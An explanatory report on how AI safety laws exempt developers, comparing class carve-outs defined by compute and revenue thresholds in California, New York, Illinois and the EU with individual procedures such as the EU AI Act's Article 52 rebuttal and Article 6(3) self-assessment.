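# Exemptions from AI safety rules: individual equivalence showings and class carve-outs

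## What is the difference between exempting a class and exempting an applicant?

An exemption frees someone from a legal duty that would otherwise apply to them. AI safety laws, like laws on aircraft and medicines, contain exemptions because a rule written for a typical case also covers people who pose little of the danger or can control it some other way. Lawmakers can exempt a whole category of such people when they write the rule, or they can let a single developer argue its own case afterwards.

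The AI rules mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. A California Assembly analysis of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's 2025 law on such models, describes them as the largest and most powerful AI systems. Nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so legislators usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Computation is counted in operations (often abbreviated FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law covers a model. Under SB 53, the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick. A developer can calculate whether its model is above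 the threshold, but the amount of computation used in training is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

A uniform requirement is a safety duty that applies in the same form to every developer or model that a law covers. SB 53 imposes several on developers of the largest models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists standardized safety frameworks, incident reporting, internal governance systems and whistleblower protections. A developer seeking an exemption from such a duty may have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The developer starts with a broad claim, for instance that nobody could use this model to make a pathogen, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence such as test results.

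An invented example helps keep the designs apart. A company trains a model on DNA and protein sequences so that drug researchers can design new proteins. The training run passes a statute's compute threshold. The statute requires every developer above the threshold to test its model before release with a fixed set of written questions, to find out whether it will help with cyberattacks or weapons, and to monitor users' conversations for misuse afterwards. The biology model has no conversations because it only takes in and returns sequences. Its developer thinks the legislature had chatbots in mind.

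### Carve-outs and dispensations

*Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) defines an "unrule" as a decision by a legislature or an agency to lift or limit an obligation, and distinguishes two types. A carveout, or class carve-out, is written into the rule or an amendment and exempts anyone who meets its criteria, without their having to ask. A dispensation, or individual exemption, comes after the rule is in place and relieves one particular person or firm of a duty that continues for everybody else. Agencies issue dispensations under many names, including waiver, variance, exception and no-action letter.

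*Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation from ACUS, the US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reserves "waiver" for relief that Congress has expressly authorized and "exemption" for relief that rests on implied authority. This distinction matters to an agency's lawyers but has little bearing on which design is safer.

Some class carve-outs only mark the limits of what a rule is meant to cover, while others exempt things the rule was meant to address. The Affordable Care Act, for example, requires only businesses with fifty or more full-time employees to provide health insurance. The "Halliburton loophole" of 2005, by contrast, freed hydraulic fracturing fluids from obligations under the Safe Drinking Water Act. According to Coglianese and colleagues, gas producers had lobbied for the change, and nobody had found the fluids safe to drink. A reader can't tell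 the two kinds apart from the text of a carve-out without knowing why legislators included it.

The two types can also be hard to tell apart. Coglianese and colleagues borrow an example from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, a state law that exempted "all" cities with a population above 165,000 and below 166,000, a class that very probably contained only one city. A compute threshold set just above one company's largest model would work the same way. Case-by-case relief can also become class-wide, when an agency announces that it will not enforce a rule against a whole group, or when it grants so many similar exemptions that the rule no longer describes actual practice. In the latter case, ACUS advises the agency to consider rewriting the regulation.

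### How common exemptions are, and how lightly the law constrains them

Critics of regulation often count pages or words that impose obligations. Researchers at the Mercatus Center built a dataset from five such terms: shall, must, may not, prohibited and required. Coglianese and colleagues copied the method and added five terms that lift obligations: waive, exclude, except, exempt and variance. They searched the main sources of US federal law for both sets of terms, including all their inflected forms. One source was the Code of Federal Regulations, the binding text of agency regulations, which has more than 57 million words according to their summary in Fortune, *The government's hidden superpower* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2020).

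The ratio of alleviating to imposing terms was similar across four sources. The 2017 Code of Federal Regulations contained 241,225 alleviating terms and 1,429,897 imposing ones, or one to 5.9. The ratio was one to 5.1 in the 2016 Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, one to 6.5 in the statutes of the United States Code, and one to 6.0 in the 1,210 costliest regulations issued between 1982 and 2016. Two coders with legal training read 150 of the terms in context and found that 95% had the meaning the method assumed.

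There is about one obligation-alleviating word for every five or six that impose an obligation. A word count ignores importance, though, and a single sentence allowing an administrator to waive a whole subpart can undo hundreds of "shalls". This is one reason the figures are presented as a lower bound. The count also captures class carve-outs much better than individual exemptions. Roughly half of the alleviating terms in the 2017 Code are the word "except", and the regulations and statutes contain only the authority to grant individual exemptions, not the exemptions themselves. The closest thing to a count of those is the number of Federal Register notices that agencies labelled as waivers or exemptions. These averaged 567 a year from 1979 to 2016, about one for every six final rules, but few agencies have any duty to publish there.

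The second half of the study, a legal analysis, matters more for designing exemptions for AI developers. An agency that wants to impose a duty must publish a proposal, take comments and print the final text, and for costly rules it must also send an economic analysis to the White House. It faces fewer procedural requirements when it grants relief from a duty. A carve-out stated in a rule goes through public comment, but an agency can also create one silently by regulating one kind of workplace and never mentioning the others. Coglianese and colleagues call the required procedures for individual exemptions "virtually nonexistent", though some statutes add their own.

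They tested openness by sampling 75 statutory provisions and 75 regulatory provisions that let agencies exempt regulated businesses. Only 15% of the statutory provisions and 20% of the regulatory ones contained anything like a disclosure requirement. They found lists of who had received an exemption for 20% and 16%, respectively. The samples are small, but the pattern has a plausible cause. An agency has its own reason to publish a rule, because it cannot enforce an unpublished one, but it loses nothing by leaving an exemption unpublished, since all it has to do is refrain from enforcing.

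Duties are easier to challenge in court than exemptions. A company under a new duty can nearly always sue, because the duty itself counts as an injury. People who lose a little protection when someone else is exempted have trouble showing an injury of their own, and each has little reason to pay for a lawyer. In the *Benzene* case of 1980, the US Supreme Court sharply limited the workplace safety agency's power to set exposure standards for toxic chemicals. The same benzene standard had left out some 800,000 service-station workers. The Court noted the exclusion but did not rule on it, and none of the parties had objected to it. Judges do strike down some exemptions, so the imbalance is a matter of degree.

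These defaults would apply to an American AI statute that merely authorized an agency to exempt developers. ACUS recommends that agencies set standards for exemptions, treat similar applicants alike, announce how long each exemption lasts and publish written reasons. These recommendations aren't binding, so legislators who want to make them mandatory would have to put them in the statute.

### What must be shown, and who decides

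People arguing about exemptions often confuse two questions. One is what an applicant has to show. An equivalence showing is evidence that the applicant's alternative provides at least as much safety as the rule would. A low-hazard showing is evidence that the model cannot cause the harm. A hardship waiver is based on the cost of compliance, whether or not safety is equal. Some statutes also let an agency excuse an applicant because doing so is in the public interest. The biology developer could in principle try any of these. It could submit its accounts to prove that the tests would bankrupt it, or argue during an epidemic that vaccine designers need the model now, though neither would be evidence of whether the model is safe.

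Exemptions also differ in who judges the showing: the developer, a public agency, or an outside assessor such as an accredited laboratory. If the developer decides without prior approval, the exemption is self-determined.

| What must be shown | Developer decides | Agency decides | Outside assessor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal safety | Invented: the biology developer substitutes its own tests and keeps a file justifying them | Federal Aviation Administration waivers for drone operators whose alternative method is just as safe | Invented: a laboratory certifies that the substitute tests are as protective as the statutory ones |
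| Low hazard | Invented: the biology developer records its own finding that the model cannot help to make a weapon | Federal Communications Commission waiver for Google's radar motion sensor, with minimal risk of interference | Invented: a laboratory tests the model and certifies the same finding |
| Hardship | (none) | Environmental Protection Agency waivers for small refineries facing "disproportionate economic hardship" | (none) |
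| Public interest | (none) | Federal Communications Commission waivers where strict compliance would work against the public interest | (none) |

The agency examples all come from Coglianese and colleagues. The combinations in the empty cells are possible, but a rule would hardly bind a firm that could certify its own hardship, and public bodies ordinarily weigh the public interest. Some decisions fit more than one row. The communications regulator granted Google's waiver only after finding little risk of interference, and it also cited the benefit to people with mobility, speech or tactile impairments, who could then operate a phone by gesture.

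Someone who distrusts "waivers" may think the standard is too weak or the judge too friendly to developers, and these problems have different remedies. A stricter standard does little good if the developer judges its own application, and even an independent laboratory cannot protect anyone if the statute requires it to consider only costs.

Somebody also has to decide whether a given model belongs to an exempt class, and usually the developer does so first. This differs from a self-determined exemption when the criterion is a plain fact, such as whether the number of training operations is below a threshold, because the developer only has to count. A developer that concludes its model "poses no significant risk" is making a safety judgement in its own favour.

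### Three routes for the biology developer

Suppose first that the statute contains a class carve-out for models that are not general-purpose. The developer then has to prove only that its model belongs to the class, by showing what data it was trained on and what its inputs and outputs are. Evidence about how dangerous the model is would be irrelevant. California's definition of a frontier model contains a similar limit. As Orrick summarizes it, a frontier model must pass the compute threshold, be trained on a broad data set, be designed for generality of output, and be adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model that only designs proteins probably falls outside that definition. A model that also predicts the effects of mutations and designs whole genomes is harder to classify, and its developer would have to argue about what "distinctive tasks" means. In either case, a hazardous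 model could be exempt because it is narrow.

To show that its model is low-hazard, a developer needs to know which harms it must rule out. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is one guide, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks and help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The biology developer can easily rule out cyberattacks, because a model that outputs only protein sequences does not write malicious code. It has about the hardest case of any applicant on biological weapons, because the skill that makes the model useful for designing medicines may also serve to design toxins. It might answer that it kept dangerous viruses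 out of the training data, but it would then have to show that a customer could not put them back by further training. The definition excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute and risks from publicly accessible information, so the developer could also try to prove that its model adds nothing to what a weapon-maker can already find. A sensible agency might well lift the cyberattack questions while leaving the biological duty in place.

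In an equivalence showing, the developer can concede that the model is dangerous and offer other protections instead. It offers to run the model only on its own servers and only for laboratories whose identity it has checked, to screen every output against known toxins and pathogens, and to replace the written questions with biological tests. It must then show that these measures provide at least as much safety as the rule would have. That comparison requires a baseline, the level of safety that the alternative is measured against.

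One federal transport statute quoted by Coglianese and colleagues permits an exemption that would likely achieve a level of safety equal to or greater than the level without the exemption. The misfit that prompted the application makes this test nearly empty if it is applied literally to the biology model. Putting written questions to a system that cannot read them yields no safety, so any alternative would match it. The wording that ACUS recommends is more demanding here, because the applicant must demonstrate conduct that achieves the same purpose as full compliance. The purpose of the invented duty is to find dangerous abilities before release and to catch misuse afterwards, so the developer's screening and biological tests would have to achieve that.

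## Which developers and models do frontier AI laws leave out as a class?

Frontier AI laws make most of their exemptions through definitions. A developer whose model falls outside the definition of a frontier model has no obligations under the statute. California, New York and Illinois now use nearly identical definitions. The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models and has separate exclusions for research, military use and open-source release.

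### Where the lines are

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets the compute threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and counts later training toward the total. A developer might use 9 × 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts at a task score. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model even though neither stage passed the threshold alone. The law covers the developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

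The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer that took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control, is a "large frontier developer" with additional duties. New York adopted a frontier law in 2025 with different thresholds, then replaced it. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies both of California's numbers and takes effect January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is closely modeled on the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

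The EU sets no revenue threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model that took 5 × 10^25 would face the EU's strictest duties but none in the three states. The EU threshold is also less rigid. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that the EU regulator may also consider measures such as benchmark results, the size of the data set, or whether the model reaches 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to risky models below the threshold, and a developer above it can contest the presumption.

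The exclusions differ a good deal in how much they remove.

| Who or what is left out | Duties removed | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Models at or below 10^26 operations (three states) | All | None; California and Illinois encourage voluntary incident reports |
| Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less (three states) | Safety framework, risk-assessment summaries, reports on internal use; also audits in Illinois and disclosure statements in New York and Illinois | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
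| Academic research at accredited New York universities (New York) | All | None |
| General-purpose models without systemic risk (EU) | Risk evaluation and mitigation, serious-incident reports, cybersecurity | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| Open-source models without systemic risk (EU) | The above, plus technical documentation and information for companies building on the model | Copyright policy, summary of training content |
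| Models solely for scientific research; systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use (EU) | All | None |

State laws require little of smaller frontier developers. Their transparency reports must include a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The developers don't have to disclose whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but the civil penalties in the California and New York statutes apply only to large frontier developers. California also forbids smaller developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and those employees can sue.

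### Universities, governments and open release

New York's academic exclusion applies to a university only "to the extent" that it is doing research on AI models, so it would not cover selling access to a frontier model. The Empire AI consortium, a computing project that New York research institutions share, is exempt without that limit. SB 53 has no academic carve-out, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. A rich research university can have well over $500 million in annual revenue, so one that trained a frontier model in California would probably count as a large frontier developer.

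The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, but giving someone access mainly to research, develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. California and New York have the same provision without the word "researching".

None of the three state definitions of a frontier model mentions military use. All three laws exclude lawful federal government activity from "catastrophic risk", and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. In New York and Illinois, a developer must be an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization, which seems to exclude a model that a government trains for itself. The EU's military exclusion applies only to exclusively military use, so a company that sells one model to both an army and the public is still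 covered for the public version.

The California and New York statutes give open-source developers no special treatment. Both define deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying, which covers publishing its weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. The EU's open-source exclusion does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

### Copies and modified versions

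The final version of New York's AI safety law leaves out distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability for far less computation. According to a client alert on the legal site JD Supra, the original law applied to models whose training exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, and to models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million.

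The deleted clause applied only to "large developers", which had to have trained a frontier model themselves and spent over $100 million on such training. A start-up that distilled a competitor's model would not have been covered under either version. The deletion mainly affects the smaller models that the biggest companies distil from their own larger ones. These smaller models may now need no transparency report. The EU partly counts distillation, because recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but the recital doesn't mention the computation used to train the larger model.

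The state laws also mostly leave out people who modify another company's frontier model. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. A person who downloads a published model and spends a few hours training away its safeguards uses far less. Under the Illinois General Assembly's draft *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the original developer would not have been responsible for the modified version, and the person who modified it would have been responsible only if they met the definition of a frontier developer themselves. The enacted definition omits this passage.

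### Why legislators use compute and revenue

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds into four types, based on the developer (staff or revenue), the resources used to make the model (including computation), the model's abilities, or its effect on the world (for example, its number of users). They recommend choosing a threshold based on the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups could reasonably use revenue, while a law against misuse of dangerous abilities should in principle use tests of those abilities.

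Legislators then turn to compute for practical reasons. A developer has to estimate compute before training anyway, to budget for it. Test results aren't available until the developer has built the model, and user numbers aren't available until after release, so a law that requires precautions during training can't depend on either. There are also fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous capability.

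The case is weaker on outside verification. Bommasani and colleagues think that whoever operates or monitors a data centre could verify a compute figure, but nobody can determine it from a finished model. Citing an earlier AI policy in New York, they warn that a rule may have little effect if each company alone decides whether it is in scope. The amended RAISE Act only partly addresses this. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, and the state publishes a list of those that have. The statement must identify the company, its offices, owners and contacts, but the statute doesn't list training computation among the required items. A developer that undercounts its training computation would not be on the list, and somebody would have to notice its absence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

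California's procedure for revising its definitions includes these same considerations. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must aim for tests that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that others can verify. Only the legislature can change the numerical thresholds.

Politics also shaped the thresholds. According to the California Assembly analysis, SB 53's sponsors responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping an earlier draft's coverage of models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. These changes don't show that the final thresholds are wrong, but they are a reason not to read $500 million as an estimate of where danger begins. The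 legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

### Dangerous models below the line, weak models above it

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provides the clearest case of a capable model that the compute threshold misses. Bommasani and colleagues listed its R1 model among the frontier models of March 2025, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and its technical report on V3 gives enough detail for an estimate. For each word fragment in the training data, V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters, and there were 14.8 trillion fragments. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per fragment:

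6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The computation used to train V3 was about a thirtieth of the state threshold and a third of the EU's. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added more, but it would have had to raise the total thirtyfold to reach 10^26. R1's place on a list of leading models shows that a developer could be near the frontier in ability while using far less computation, though it doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous.

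In September 2025, the research group Epoch AI published further evidence that training compute can misrank models by capability. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than the company's older and generally less capable GPT-4.5. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's focus on later-stage training, especially reinforcement learning, of a smaller model. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, and the estimate doesn't show whether either model exceeded the 10^26 threshold. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

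The state laws count reinforcement learning towards a model's total training computation, so a developer can't avoid coverage by moving work into that stage. But if an operation used there adds more ability than one used in the original run, a model can be more capable than you would expect from its total. A bigger gap is that the laws don't count computation at run time. Many current models give better answers when they work on a question for longer, trying and checking several approaches. A customer who pays for more of this computation can get abilities that the same model didn't show in a quick test.

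A threshold can also cover models that pose little danger, though this is easier to imagine than to document. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model for text, sound and video with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, much of it spent on video, and tests show that it knows less about pathogens and hacking than models anyone can already download. This could well happen because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, different kinds of data need very different amounts of computation. The model would still count as a frontier model. A fixed threshold also covers more and more older models that are well behind the best as training methods become more efficient. In both cases the developer must write documents of little use, and in Illinois a large developer must also pay for an audit. These requirements cost money, though little compared with a training run of this size. If the threshold misses a dangerous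 model, the state doesn't get a framework, test results or an incident report.

Revenue thresholds can also leave out developers of very large models. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 on a plan to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. A company following that plan could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and have no revenue. None of the three states would require it to have a safety framework, nor would they require a transparency report, because it had deployed nothing. The thresholds also take effect late because they use revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose sales rise from $200 million to $3 billion in one year does not count as "large" until the following January.

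### Covering developers instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should target companies rather than models. They suggest covering companies that spend a large amount each year on AI research and development, or on computation, which would leave out small companies altogether. They doubt that any property of a single model will remain a good proxy for danger as training methods change. They also think that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including how well it protects its weights and research secrets from theft and what it does with models it never releases. A company-level rule could cover all of this without anyone having to decide whether a modified version is a new model.

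The state laws already require a large frontier developer's framework to address the security of unreleased weights, internal governance and risks from internal use. But the duty begins only once the developer has started a training run above 10^26 operations, and the framework applies only to its frontier models. If the duty depended on spending instead, a large lab couldn't avoid it by getting the same capability from smaller runs.

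Bommasani and colleagues are wary of thresholds based on the developer. They argue that leading AI companies can look small by conventional measures such as headcount, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI research spending avoids most of this criticism, because it would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales and leave out a supermarket chain with a modest AI team.

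It doesn't answer their other objection, that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. Someone who distils a leading model, or retrains a published one, might spend only a few million dollars and stay far below a trigger meant for the largest developers. A defender of the proposal could reply that small developers usually reach a dangerous ability after the large ones, so the large companies' tests give the public some warning. That seems right for abilities that depend on scale. But the smaller developer would still have no duty under the proposal, and the warning may come very late if copying takes only weeks.

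Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as a simple first filter to pick out developers who deserve a closer look. Weak models above the compute threshold can then avoid the heavier duties, because someone examines them before imposing those duties. But the filter will miss dangerous models below the threshold unless a second test, such as an evaluation of the model's abilities, applies there too. That evaluation can't be done until the model exists, and Bommasani and colleagues say it is still unclear which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough.

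## Where does AI law in force let a developer argue its own case?

A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in American state law, has no procedure for proving to California, New York or Illinois that the model is harmless. Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act does provide such a procedure, though it is narrower than it first appears. The Act also lets companies decide for themselves that some applications are not high-risk, and it lets developers of the most capable models choose how to meet duties they can't avoid. All three states would accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but an official deciding whether a rule is equivalent compares the two sets of rules and never looks at a developer's model.

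### Contesting the presumption of systemic risk

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold of 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The presumption is rebuttable, so it stands unless somebody disproves it. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 52*, a page with the text as amended to 27 July 2026, gives the procedure for contesting this classification.

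The provider must first report its own model to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this deadline can arrive before training is complete, because companies plan training on this scale well in advance. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider calculated it.

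The provider may attach arguments to this notice. They must be "sufficiently substantiated" and demonstrate that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, so if the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the presumption stands and the Commission doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

A provider that notifies before training has no finished model to test. The Commission therefore accepts forecasts as well as results, including benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. It strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on the model's abilities:

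- its architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples
- how the provider selected and processed the data, and which training techniques it used
- the kinds of input and output, the tools the model is expected to use, and how much text it can take in at once

A forecast of this kind can support a claim that the model will be less capable overall than its rivals. It is much weaker evidence about a particular ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software, because that ability may not follow the average score.

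### What counts as a good argument

The provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission then considers whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, which is a demanding standard. It also considers how far the model's training computation exceeds the threshold.

This procedure suits a case like the video-heavy model imagined earlier, which was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations but scores low on tests of knowledge about pathogens and hacking. Its provider could submit those scores and explain that most of the computation went to video. The Commission would still count the model's computation against it, since it is twelve times the threshold, even though that excess is what the provider is trying to explain. The invented biology developer probably wouldn't need Article 52 at all, because the Commission doesn't consider a model general-purpose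 if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, however much computation went into it.

The Commission holds that a model with dangerous abilities still poses systemic risk even if the provider's safeguards screen every customer and block every harmful answer, and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk. Article 52 therefore allows a low-hazard showing but not an equivalence showing based on other protections. This seems right for a decision about classification, because users may find ways around a safeguard, and the duties that follow from the classification are what oblige a provider to check whether its safeguards work. The provider can still use its safeguards to help meet those duties.

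A bigger difficulty is that the main test is relative. The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to move as models improve. A model that could give real help to someone building a weapon might be among the most advanced this year and well behind next year. A provider notifying a similar model next year would have a better argument that the model falls outside the class, although it would be no safer. A provider that concedes its model is among the most advanced can still claim that it presents no systemic risk, but that is harder to argue, because safeguards are ruled out as evidence and it's not obvious what other evidence would be left.

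### After the Commission decides

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. The Commission must also give reasons in its final decision. If it rejects the arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification, not from the date of the decision.

Filing arguments doesn't suspend those duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer, so a provider must comply until the Commission accepts its arguments. This removes most of the reason to file a weak case just to gain time. It also reduces the benefit of a strong case, since the provider may have paid for much of the evaluation before the Commission replies.

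If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider is free of the extra duties once it learns of the decision, but it keeps the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model provider. It must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. The duty to notify again matters because developers keep training their models after release, and a few months of reinforcement learning could make the benchmark scores in the original application useless as evidence.

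The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, even after accepting such arguments. Six months after a designation, the provider may ask for a reassessment, but it needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the request fails, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

Article 52 gives the right to request reassessment only to providers of designated models. If a model crossed the compute threshold and the Commission rejected its provider's arguments, the provider has no express right to try again, even if newer models are now far more capable. It can still write to the Commission, but the Commission has no stated duty to reconsider.

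No provider seems to have said publicly that it has tried to rebut the presumption, and the Act wouldn't necessarily make an attempt public. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish the arguments it receives or its reasons for accepting them. If a provider succeeded, its model would be missing from the list, just like a model that never came near the threshold. Coglianese and colleagues found the same lack of disclosure in most of the American exemption provisions they sampled.

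When a provider's argument succeeds, the Commission decides that its model doesn't belong in the class to which the duty applies. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference guide for staff at AI companies, calls this a waiver. That fairly describes the effect, but legally the Commission isn't excusing the provider from a duty that covers its model.

### Deciding for yourself that a system is not high-risk

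The AI Act regulates AI systems, the applications people use, separately from the models inside them. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing. A system for one of these uses is normally high-risk, so its provider must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the provider decides whether its own system qualifies.

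The amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, has four conditions, and on its wording a provider needs to meet only one. The system must be intended to do one of the following (the examples are invented):

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as filing job applications by reference number
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as tidying the language of a finished assessment
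- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human judgement unless a person properly reviews it, such as flagging a teacher whose marks have suddenly become harsher
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make, such as translating an applicant's documents

These conditions describe what a system is for. A provider relying on them doesn't have to measure how often the system causes harm or test it against anything. The provider also defines the intended purpose, which gives it considerable influence over the result. But it can't give regulators one purpose and customers another, because the Act defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation together.

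The exception never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health, economic situation or reliability. A program that ranks job applicants by their likely performance is therefore high-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final choice and the provider calls the ranking preparatory.

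A provider that uses the exception must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and give the document to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, kept both duties but shortened the database entry. The provider must still state which condition it relies on, but no longer has to briefly summarize its grounds or list the member states where the system is available.

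Parliament and the Council justified the change as a way to cut costs, and described registration itself as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The summary of grounds would have shown outsiders why a provider thought its hiring tool was harmless. Without it, a journalist or rejected applicant can find out that the provider called the tool a "narrow procedural task", but not how it reached that view. An authority can still request the full assessment if something prompts it to.

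Under Article 52, a frontier developer has to persuade the Commission and comply while it waits, whereas the provider of a hiring tool grants itself the exemption and carries on unless an authority intervenes. This difference is partly due to the number of companies involved. Few companies train models above 10^25 operations, so the Commission can read every application. Far more sell software for recruitment or education, and prior approval for all of them would need a much larger staff. But the two procedures are likely to lead to different errors, because a provider that resolves doubts in its own favour may never hear from anyone who disagrees.

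The Commission can add to these conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence of listed systems that pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Providers cannot yet have much experience with any of this, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for listed systems until 2 December 2027.

The European Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on how to apply Article 6. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out in May and are subject to revision. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect.

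Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority allow a particular high-risk system onto its market before the usual conformity assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission is temporary, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so Article 46 changes the timing of the assessment more than the standard the system must meet. It covers high-risk systems and doesn't exempt a frontier model from its systemic-risk duties.

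### Using other methods than the Code of Practice

A provider whose model does pose systemic risk has some choice in how it complies, because the Act states its duties broadly. For example, the provider must evaluate the model and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't prescribe how many testers to hire or how long to give them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily, fills in much of this detail. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies to which its safety and security chapter applies. Meta declined to sign.

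Article 55 requires a company that, like Meta, has not signed the Code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The company could instead follow a formal European standard, if a suitable one exists. The Commission expects a non-signatory to explain how its measures fulfil the Act's duties, and suggests a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures.

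The Code's provisions on testing show what a gap analysis might involve. Signatories generally have to bring in qualified independent evaluators for a new model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model. The Code recommends giving testers at least twenty business days of access before release. Suppose a non-signatory has only its own staff test the model, but for three months, and pays outside hackers for every safeguard they defeat. In its gap analysis, the company would acknowledge that it didn't use independent evaluators and argue that the longer testing finds the same dangerous abilities. The Commission might answer that extra time can't replace independence, since the company's own staff may be reluctant to report a problem that would delay a release.

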